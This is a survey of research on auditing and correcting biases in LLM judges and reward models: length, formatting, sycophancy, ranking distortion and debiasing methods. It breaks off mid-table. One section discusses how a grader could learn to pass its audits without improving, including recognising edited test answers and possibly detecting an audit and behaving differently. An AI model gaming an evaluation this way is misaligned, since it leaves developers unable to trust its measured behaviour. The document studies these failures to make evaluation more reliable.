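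Counting only flipped verdicts misses some effects. In the tests of tone, citations on the worse answer, claimed majorities and order, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without a change of verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict flipped. In most tests, the flips were concentrated among close calls. Verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped 30% of the time, and those above 0.9 only 3%. The exceptions were tone and citations on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

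## When is a grader's response to a feature a flaw?

An audit can show that a grader responds to a feature, but not whether it should. For example, five judges from 2026 marked down padded answers, which is a flaw if the padding was harmless but good judgment if it made the answers harder to follow. An auditor can call an effect a flaw because the feature is irrelevant to what the grader is supposed to assess (the rubric standard), because people don't share the grader's preference (the human standard), or because the effect changes which system ranks higher (the ranking standard). These standards can give different results, since a preference for bullet points may have no basis in the rubric but still match what people like.

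### What the rubric rules out

The rubric standard works best when the rubric is narrow. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system that scores written answers for particular competencies and is not supposed to count writing quality. Meaningless padding, such as a rephrasing of the question, did not affect the scores. Duplicated text generally lowered them, whereas it had raised scores in older systems without LLMs. The study presents the lower scores as an advantage over systems that reward length. Under a strict reading of the rubric standard, though, the penalty is also a flaw, because an answer pasted twice shows the same competency as an answer given once.

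Most rubrics don't cover most features, so someone has to decide what a rubric implies about them. Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge whether edits made a scientific claim go further than its evidence. The annotators agreed at least 97% of the time on changes of format, register and word order, but only 69% of the time on padding and 40% on elaboration. The researchers therefore dropped padding and elaboration from the audit.

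Part of the trouble was that the language model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In one batch of 46 padded sentences, a majority of the annotators thought that 31 had changed the claim. A software filter for such phrases cut this to 5, but agreement stayed near 60%. One annotator still thought that 32 of the 46 had changed the claim, mostly because the edits described something more precisely, while the other two almost never did. The written guidelines did not settle whether such edits change the claim. A grader's reaction to them would therefore match the judgment of one careful annotator but not that of the other two.

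Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, propose that preferring the longer answer is acceptable if its content is better, and a bias if its content is the same or worse. Under this rule alone, a reward model that always picks the longer answer would pass whenever that answer is better, even though it chose by length. Kim, Oh and Lee therefore also vary the length of the answers while keeping the content, and flag a comparison as biased if more than half of the variants reverse the preference.

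### Do people share the preference?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared graders with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and used the double-rewriting method RATE to produce two answers to each, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

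They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the grader prefers the answer with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the grader and the human majority prefer different answers

People have a skew too, and Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a grader's skew should be close to it. These are the results for the reward models:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew |
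|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Similar or slightly lower | About 50% |

An auditor who didn't compare the graders with people would probably draw the wrong conclusions. People share the preference for structure, which would otherwise look extreme. The reward models chose jargon about half the time, which on its own would suggest indifference, but people chose it only about a fifth of the time. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did, though they differed from people most on length and vagueness.

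Matching people's skew does not guarantee agreement on individual pairs. The reward models' skew for sycophancy was close to people's, but they still disagreed with the majority on about 41% of the pairs. Two unrelated graders that each chose the sycophantic answer half the time would disagree on 50%. For structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 13% to 15% of the pairs, but two unrelated graders that each chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time would disagree on 19%.

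The votes on single pairs were also noisy. The published agreement rate implies that only about 14 of the 89 usable length pairs drew a unanimous vote, or 16%, which is less than the 25% expected from three people tossing coins. No grader could be expected to match such votes exactly, so the skews are better evidence than the miscalibration rates. The 33.7% for length has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is still well below 60.1%.

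Some of the pairs may also have differed in more than the target feature. In the paper's example of length, the longer answer adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. For structure, the published instruction for producing the plainer version is to remove agreeable language, with no mention of structure. It is identical to the instruction for sycophancy, so it is probably a copying error. If the researchers did use it, the 89.5% figure is hard to interpret.

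The human standard also depends on who judges the answers and which answers they compare. Paid online workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features, while the researchers judged vagueness. In the data used to train the reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it, compared with 20.9% in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated. In ordinary answers, jargon may also come with expertise. A reward model could therefore fit its training data and still disagree with people in a controlled comparison.

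### When people share the bias

If a grader's purpose is to predict which answers users will like, a preference it shares with people is not a flaw. A developer may want the reward models' preference for lists, for example. If the purpose is to measure accuracy, the same preference is an error, and comparing the grader's judgments with people's won't reveal it because people make the same error.

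It is harder to decide when a grader's response to sycophancy is a flaw. One of the test questions was "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A judge that chose the flattering answer half the time would match the human voters, but a developer who wants candid answers might consider that far too often. The voters were also reading somebody else's question, and the person who asked it might enjoy the flattery more. A grader that matched the people asking the questions more closely could therefore be worse for the developer's purpose.

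HUB-J looks for features that explain why a judge disagrees with people, so it would tend to miss a bias that both share. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that scoring judges by their agreement with people can also hide differences between the judges. In its comparison, one of four models showed no preference for length. The paper advises developers to decide which biases are acceptable for their own use.

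### Why a longer answer can be better

Length often brings the standards into conflict, because extra words may contain something that readers want. *Judging the Judges*, for example, counts it as a success when a judge prefers a full answer to a truncated one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

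quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the question.

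One study measured how the length and detail of an answer affect its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 was the judge and wrote both sets of answers, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50% by definition. Pasting an answer three times, which adds words but no information, lowered the win rate. Asking for a concise answer reduced it to 16%, and asking for a detailed one raised it to 66%. When people judged, the figures were 11% and 62%, so GPT-4's preference for detail was no stronger than theirs.

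The split between information mass and desirability explains less than it seems to, because Hu and colleagues do not measure desirability separately and can use it to account for any result that information mass does not explain. For example, answers full of broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as ordinary ones but won far less often, which they attribute to low desirability.

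Their data are more useful for showing how a correction for length can go too far. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if length had no influence. Hu and colleagues compare it with human votes and call it unreliable, because length affects what people prefer. They also collected votes against reference answers of similar length:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate, usual references | Human win rate, references of similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
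|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The criticism is partly unfair. The length-controlled rate is meant to remove the influence of length, so the votes on answers of similar length are the better comparison, and the rate is much closer to those votes. It still seems to overcorrect for the third instruction, where it removes all of an advantage that people recognized even at similar lengths.

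The paper also reports that ten reward models all gave the detailed answers their highest average scores and the concise ones their lowest, which it calls length bias. People ranked the three kinds of answers in the same order, so this result alone doesn't show a flaw. An audit would have to show that the models' scores favor detail more strongly than people's judgments do, or that the scores rise when an answer gets extra words that carry no information.

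### Does the effect change which system wins?

Many users of graders only want to know which of two systems is better. Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus β points for each unit of a feature. Averaging over each system's answers and subtracting gives

measured gap = true gap + β × (average feature level of A − average feature level of B)

The last term, the distortion, is the effect per unit multiplied by the difference between the systems. If a grader adds 0.2 points per 100 words and system A's answers are 150 words longer on average, the distortion is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points in A's favor. If B's answers are really better by 0.2 points, the grader will put A ahead by 0.1.

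A large effect is harmless if the systems being compared do not differ in the feature. A grader that adds a full point per 100 words will still compare two systems fairly if both average 250 words. A much smaller effect can reverse a close ranking if one system writes far more than the other. Auditors therefore need to combine the audit result with a measurement of the systems, such as their average word counts. Their conclusion holds only for the current systems. If a developer trains one of them on the grader's scores, its answers may grow longer, and a previously harmless effect will start to matter.

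Hu and colleagues provide a real example. They compared the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the answers about 80 words longer at all three model sizes. It raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the usual AlpacaEval references, but by 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length. Length may therefore account for about 1.4 to 1.5 points of each gain, or 16% to 32% of the total. The improvement was real, but the usual benchmark overstated it. (The estimate is rough because the two tests used different reference answers.)

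*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested audio models as judges of spoken answers and found a bias that did little damage to a ranking. When people had called a pair a tie, every judge tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems still correlated at about 0.9 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues explain that the bias mattered mainly in close comparisons, with ties making up only about 20% of the data, and that it did not favor particular systems.

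Other evidence is less reassuring about close comparisons. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that, for the judges and data it studied, a judge's mistakes on individual verdicts had more than a limited effect on rankings, contrary to the common view. Different judges tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons, so their errors did not average out. A majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

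The distortion formula describes averages over many answers, and it is of little use when a grader must choose the best of several answers to one question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of items in a rubric changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for the judge with the least overall bias, the top-ranked candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, because effects that cancel out across many answers can still change which answer ranks first on a single prompt.

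The formula also requires an estimate of β that does not include real quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that ordinary comparison data cannot separate β from real quality. It proposes testing each judge against a few trusted labels or comparing different presentations of the same content, much as an audit does. Among fifteen judges, it found a strong preference for length in cheap models and none in the leading ones, so an estimate from one judge may not apply to another.

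This problem affects corrections for self-preference too. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyzed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and estimated a bonus of 0.411 for models from its own family. If the bonus is in log-odds, as is usual in such models, it would raise an even chance of winning to 60%. Rival developers' systems always differ in family, so any such effect distorts their ranking. But with GPT-4 as the only judge, we cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether its family received a bonus or wrote better answers, so the estimate must depend on the statistical model's other assumptions.

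### Distortion in pass-or-fail grading

For yes-or-no verdicts, the distortion is the difference between the grader's net errors on the two systems. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the formula for each side of a comparison:

net error = false-positive rate × share of true negatives − false-negative rate × share of true positives

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, whether system A or system B wrote them. If 80% of A's answers and 40% of B's are good, the grader will understate A's pass rate by 6 points and overstate B's by 2, so it will report a gap of 32 points instead of 40. Error rates like these shrink the gap without reversing it, but the order can flip if the rates differ between the systems.

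Crayton tested this on comparisons between prompts, not systems. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer recorded whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On 300 matched cases, it found that prompts expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than neutral prompts. A separate LLM rater found a difference of only 2.3 points. The scorer's excess of 7.0 points had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons kept their direction. The scorer may not be at fault, because the reference labels came from an LLM and not from people, but its high overall score clearly did not show that its comparisons between prompts were accurate.

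### Failing to respond

A grader can also be flawed because it does not respond to something that matters. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 sensitivity pairs, each with one answer written to satisfy a medical rubric and one written to violate it. The full results were:

| Verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only the satisfying answer | 186 | 37.7% |
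| Passed only the violating answer | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict therefore stayed the same in 44.4% of pairs. (The paper gives 39.6%, which does not match its own counts.) A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get both answers right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%, so this judge responded to the content, but weakly. It passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones.

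Weak sensitivity can distort a ranking as much as bias can. If system A satisfies the rubric in 80% of its answers and system B in 60%, a judge with these pass rates will report a gap of about 4 points instead of 20. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 25 times as many answers. An irrelevant feature that raises B's pass rate by 5 points would also put the worse system ahead.

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions. Some of these double failures may be correct. If "names the correct dose" becomes "names an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose should fail both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but even when a criterion is properly reversed, an answer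 may not meet exactly one of the two versions.

Graders may also detect some important changes more reliably than others. In Chen and colleagues' audit of scientific claims, extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21%. All seven judges were more sensitive to edits that widened a claim than to edits that made it more certain, by an average of 12 percentage points. The human annotators recognized both kinds of edit about equally well.

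## Can audit results be used to correct a grader?

Developers can use audit results to correct a grader by retraining it on edited pairs or by adjusting its scores without retraining. Both methods have reduced measured biases, but both can overcorrect, for example by turning a preference for long answers into a penalty on them. A correction also fits only the audited version of the grader.

### Retraining on edited answers

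Counterfactual data augmentation means adding edited pairs to a grader's training data so that it stops rewarding, or starts noticing, a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried it on the four reward models in their audit of length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They repeated these steps for each feature:

1. Take the preference data on which the models had originally trained, where each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer.
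2. Find pairs in which neither answer has the feature.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature.
4. Train the model further on the new pairs, with the chosen answer still marked as better.

They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority (miscalibration) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed.

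The averages hide large differences between features. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

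Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. (The intervals treat the verdicts before and after training as separate samples, but both came from the same test pairs, so a paired analysis might have been more precise.) The audit had already shown that the models' preferences for structure and sycophancy were no stronger than people's, so training against these features could only move the models away from people's preferences.

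The form of the training pairs helps explain the overshoot. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus β points for having the feature. In every new pair the answer with the feature is the loser, so the winner's lead is

lead = (winner's quality − loser's quality) − β

The usual training loss is −log σ(lead), where σ converts the lead into a probability of winning. This loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows, so training pushes β down to zero and then below it, until the other training examples stop it or training ends. A model trained on such pairs therefore learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it.

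### How different was the test from the training?

Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs covered the same five features as their training pairs, and GPT-4o added the features using the same rewriting instructions. The test pairs used different questions and had a different structure. Each training pair contained a chosen answer and an edited rejected answer, while each test pair contained two rewrites of the same answer.

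The experiment therefore shows that the correction carries over to new questions, but not that a model corrected for GPT-4o's jargon would also stop favoring jargon written by people or by another model. The models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's rewrites, a risk discussed in the next section. The stable RewardBench scores don't resolve this, because they measure general accuracy rather than how the models respond to these features.

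He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used similar training pairs but a more independent test. They trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another, so they also needed no list of suspected features. To check a reason, they added the proposed behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell.

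After the explainers were trained on the results of these checks, 38% to 48% of their proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Most proposals still failed, so the checks remain necessary. He and colleagues then picked out the behaviors that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to rejected answers and retrained the reward model. They report that it became more robust on two bias benchmarks built by other researchers and largely kept its general ability.

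### Training on what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the opposite approach with a method called Crome. It needs no list of irrelevant features because it starts from the relevant ones:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should determine the grade, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites weaker answers to improve one of these qualities and stronger answers to damage one. In each resulting pair, the better version should win.
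3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. If two answers about vaccines appear under a question about bicycle repair, for example, neither deserves to win, however long or well formatted it is.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The tied pairs have their own loss. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

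−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is smallest when d is zero and rises equally on both sides. Unlike the loss for ordinary pairs, it gives the training a place to stop. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would push tied answers apart and is presumably a misprint.)

On RewardBench, a pairwise model trained with Crome was 87.8% accurate, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Srivastava and colleagues also recreated reWordBench, Wu and colleagues' test of harmless changes such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Crome outperformed its rivals on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, although its training targeted none of them. This result is better evidence of a general correction than a test built with the training prompts. The tied pairs contributed to this robustness, since a version trained without them was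 less robust than every version with some kind of tie.

Crome still depends on a list of qualities, though, because a language model has to decide which ones matter and then change them correctly. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B did this job, Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. The ties may also fail to remove a bias completely, since a model could learn to ignore length when neither answer is relevant but still reward it when both are. When answers were scored one at a time, one version of Crome was 65.8% accurate on the hardest chat questions, compared with 69.2% for RRM.

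### Adjusting the score

The most direct use of an audit is to subtract the measured effect:

corrected score = original score − β × amount of the feature

If the audit finds that a grader adds 0.2 points per 100 words, the auditor can correct for this by subtracting 0.6 points from the score of a 300-word answer. This requires no training and works with any grader that returns a number. But the 0.2-point estimate is an average, and it applies only to the kind of lengthening that the auditor tested.

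Developers often estimate the adjustment from ordinary scores rather than edited pairs. Locally weighted regression (LWR), for instance, estimates the score that a reward model typically gives at each length and subtracts it. This has the same flaw as comparing long and short answers in an archive. Suppose the grader adds 0.2 points per 100 words for length alone, and longer answers in the data are also better by 0.5 points per 100 words. The regression slope will be 0.7, and the adjustment will subtract all of it. A long answer will then score 0.5 points less per 100 words than an equally good short one.

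Other methods intervene inside the reward model while it is grading. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, recorded the activity of every neuron on 500 RewardBench examples. They picked the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with any of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model grades an answer, the method fixes these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values, so their activity no longer varies between answers.

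Correlation is a weak basis for choosing neurons, because one that responds to thoroughness will also correlate with length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used something closer to audit pairs. They took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model make a more verbose version of each. The average difference in the reward model's internal activity between the verbose and concise versions gives a direction, p. If h is the activity for a new answer, the corrected activity is

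h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The final score is then calculated from what remains.

Removing the direction that corresponds to hedging also reduced the penalty for it. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the accuracy of the five reward models by an average of 22.6%. Sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models were harder to correct. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method suits features that a reward model represents roughly along one direction.

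### When a correction goes too far

Overall accuracy can hide an overcorrection. Shinoda and colleagues tested several corrections of the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model picked the better answer. The overall figure also includes a third, intermediate group.

| Correction | Better answer is more elaborate | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
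|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| LWR | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Fixing selected neurons | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

LWR raised accuracy by 30 points where the better answer was plainer and lowered it by 29 where the better answer was more elaborate, so the last column shows almost no change. A developer who reported only the first group could present the correction as highly successful.

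*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this comparison to measure length bias, subtracting a judge's accuracy when the shorter answer is better from its accuracy when the longer one is better. The same subtraction for elaborate and plain answers gives +38.6 for the uncorrected model and −20.4 after LWR, so the bias became smaller but changed direction.

LWR did much better on RewardBench. The accuracy gap between comparisons where the better answer was longer and those where it was shorter fell from 17.2 to 7.5 points, and overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. The same correction of the same model can therefore be about right for one set of answers and far too strong for another.

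Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that fixing neurons avoided the trade-off, but with this model it left the bias in place. The gap stayed at 17.2 points on RewardBench and grew slightly on RM-Bench. Their stronger evidence comes from using the corrected reward models to choose training data for chatbots. When they used GRM, a smaller reward model, to choose the data for Llama 3 8B, the correction raised the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%.

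The fixed length penalty had a more ambiguous effect in that experiment. It made the chatbot's answers 28% shorter and raised its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether the penalty improved the chatbot depends on which win rate better matches what users want.

Retraining can also turn a bias toward long answers into a bias against them. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models chose a correct mathematics answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was verbose (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Some penalty for padding is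 reasonable, but not one large enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose answers in both kinds of model.

Human labels can help keep an adjustment from overshooting. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence to match how often people choose the same answer. It does this within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where the first answer is longer. Across five datasets, the method cut length-related error by a median of about 60% and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points. Specifying in advance which features to check cut length-related error by about another third, so an audit could help by supplying that list. But the method corrects only departures from people's choices, so it doesn't correct biases that the judge and people share. It also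 can't show that length itself changed a verdict.

### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method limits how far an irrelevant change can move a judge's scores:

1. The judge scores a fixed batch of answers.
2. The auditor makes many copies of the batch, changes one answer in each in a way that should not matter, such as its formatting, and has the judge score them.
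3. The auditor calculates Δ, the typical distance between the original list of scores and the new ones (the root mean square).
4. The method pulls every score toward a central value, multiplying its distance from that value by a factor α.
5. It adds a little random noise.

The guarantee is that a random change of the chosen kind will move the list of final scores by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. In the main version, this requires

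α × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ

Feuer and colleagues report results for τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. If Δ is 1 point, α must then be below 0.035, so two answers that were 4 points apart end up less than 0.15 points apart.

This makes the scores more stable but not fairer. Shrinking reduces a bias and a real difference in quality by the same factor, and it never changes the order of two answers. If good formatting had put the worse answer ahead, that answer stays ahead unless the noise reverses the order. The guarantee doesn't require noise either, since the theorem sets only a maximum for it. The final scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, which Feuer and colleagues present as preserved signal. A high correlation with biased rankings could also mean that the method preserved the bias.

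The guarantee covers one judge, one batch and the kinds of change the auditor measured. It extends to unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than the measured ones. It is an average over random changes to one answer at a time, so it does not cover a comparison in which one system formats all its answers and the other formats none. The auditor must estimate Δ from a limited number of copies, and an estimate that is too low would weaken the guarantee. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the resulting scores are accurate.

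### Why an upgrade needs a new audit

A correction that suits one judge can be useless or harmful for another. In *Judging the Judges*, one strategy combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and grading each pair in both orders. It raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The direction of a bias can also differ between judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored invented citations, while some newer judges penalize them. If a developer subtracted points for invented citations to correct GPT-3.5 Turbo, keeping that correction after switching to one of those newer judges would make the new judge's penalty worse.

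Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied replacements of this kind. They compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks attractive, they added the same harmless padding to answers and measured the judges' bias toward it. The bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. These are different families of models, so the gap does not measure the effect of a single upgrade. But if a MiniMax release replaced the smallest Qwen3 model as judge, a penalty set for the Qwen3 model would be about four times too strong.

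A newer version is not necessarily a better judge, either. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but none of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases found a significant change in accuracy. The newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four releases. The lowest rate was 11.7%, and the difference is small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that the upgrades reduced position bias.

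Yang, Hou and Yang recommend that reports on LLM judges include a padding test, a test with the answers in reverse order, and the share of replies that the software failed to read. After an upgrade, a developer can run the old edited pairs through the new version, which requires only new grading calls. It is best to run them first without the old correction and then with it. If the new version has no length bias, for example, an old length penalty will show up as a bias against long answers.

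## Can a grader learn to pass its audits without improving?

Yes, training can teach a grader to recognize edited answers without judging them any better. A developer who tries many graders on one audit may also pick one that scored best by chance. Correcting one bias can let another determine which answers win. A grader might also detect an audit and behave differently during it, although there is no direct evidence of this yet.

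### Learning the marks of an edited answer

When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models, GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing answer in each new pair. The loser therefore had the target feature, such as jargon, but also everything else that GPT-4o does to a text. Since GPT-4o tends to correct typing errors, a reward model might learn that clean spelling marks the worse answer. It could then pass an audit that compares original answers with GPT-4o's jargon-filled versions, even if it still favored jargon. (Their own test was safer, because it compared two rewrites.)

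One defense is to use a different rewriting model for the test. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* did this. GPT-4o wrote losing answers for training that contained errors along with cues such as a confident tone or a citation, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers for the test. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader picked the better answer:

| Grader | Training | Original pairs | Pairs with cues added |
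|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | With biased losers | 77.2 | 83.7 |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5 7B | With biased losers | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5 7B | With biased losers | 72.1 | 77.4 |

The training clearly worked on another model's rewrites, so GPT-4o's quirks cannot explain the whole gain. But the results look too good, because a grader that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both sets of pairs, and the trained graders do 5 to 6.5 points better when cues are present. In most of the test pairs, Gemini had strengthened the cue in the worse answer and weakened it in the better one, so a grader that had learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad answer would score higher on them.

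The rewritten pairs may also have been easier, since the researchers kept only those on which a stronger model still agreed with the human preference. That probably isn't the full explanation, because by the paper's counts, one of the most robust existing reward models picked the better answer in 83.0% of the original pairs and 81.5% of the rewritten ones.

An auditor can tell whether a grader ignores a cue or has learned to penalize it by also adding the cue to the better answer. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time without cues. If it ignores them, it will stay near 80% wherever they appear. If it has learned to penalize them, it might score 90% when the worse answer has the cue and 65% when the better one does. The gender and race tests in the same benchmark come close to this check, because they add a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. But the benchmark's overall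 accuracy combines these tests with the others, so it could hide a drop in accuracy on them.

A grader may also pass because it has stopped responding to things that matter, which sensitivity pairs can detect. In the same study, raising the ratio of biased to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 1:1 did not make the LLM judge more robust. Cues overturned 11.9% of its correct verdicts, compared with 10.8% at the lower ratio. Its agreement with the labels on RMB, a general benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. Sensitivity pairs that damage one quality at a time, such as accuracy or relevance, could show which qualities such a judge had begun to miss.

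The correction itself can also separate the rewriting model's habits from the feature. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a reward model's internal activity, with one component for each feature, such as length or confidence. A separate term captures what all the rewrites have in common, which keeps it out of the feature components. The method then adjusts only the reward model's last step, which turns the internal activity into a score.

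On the RM-Bench comparisons where the better answer is the plainer one, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points. Ordinary retraining with their edited pairs raised the average by 2.0 points and lowered one model's accuracy. The two methods differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much the separate term contributed. A reward model that had learned to penalize elaborate answers would also do well on this test.

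### Does a correction transfer to other features?

Researchers faced this question with text classifiers first. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both.

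Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the benefit of training on counterfactual pairs depends on which features the editors change. A model trained on such pairs learns to use the edited features but may neglect relevant features that nobody edited. The pairs can even strengthen misleading correlations elsewhere in the data. A grader trained on pairs that differ in factual accuracy might therefore respond better to errors but worse to irrelevance.

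A direct test is to audit a feature that was held out of training. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that other researchers had trained on four kinds of bias. The detector reads a judge's verdict and comments on any bias it finds, and the judge then reconsiders. The test covered those four kinds and three new ones, with about 500 items for each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the judge alone. For answer order, it gives the change in how often the judge kept its choice when the answers swapped places.

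| Feature | In the detector's training? | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
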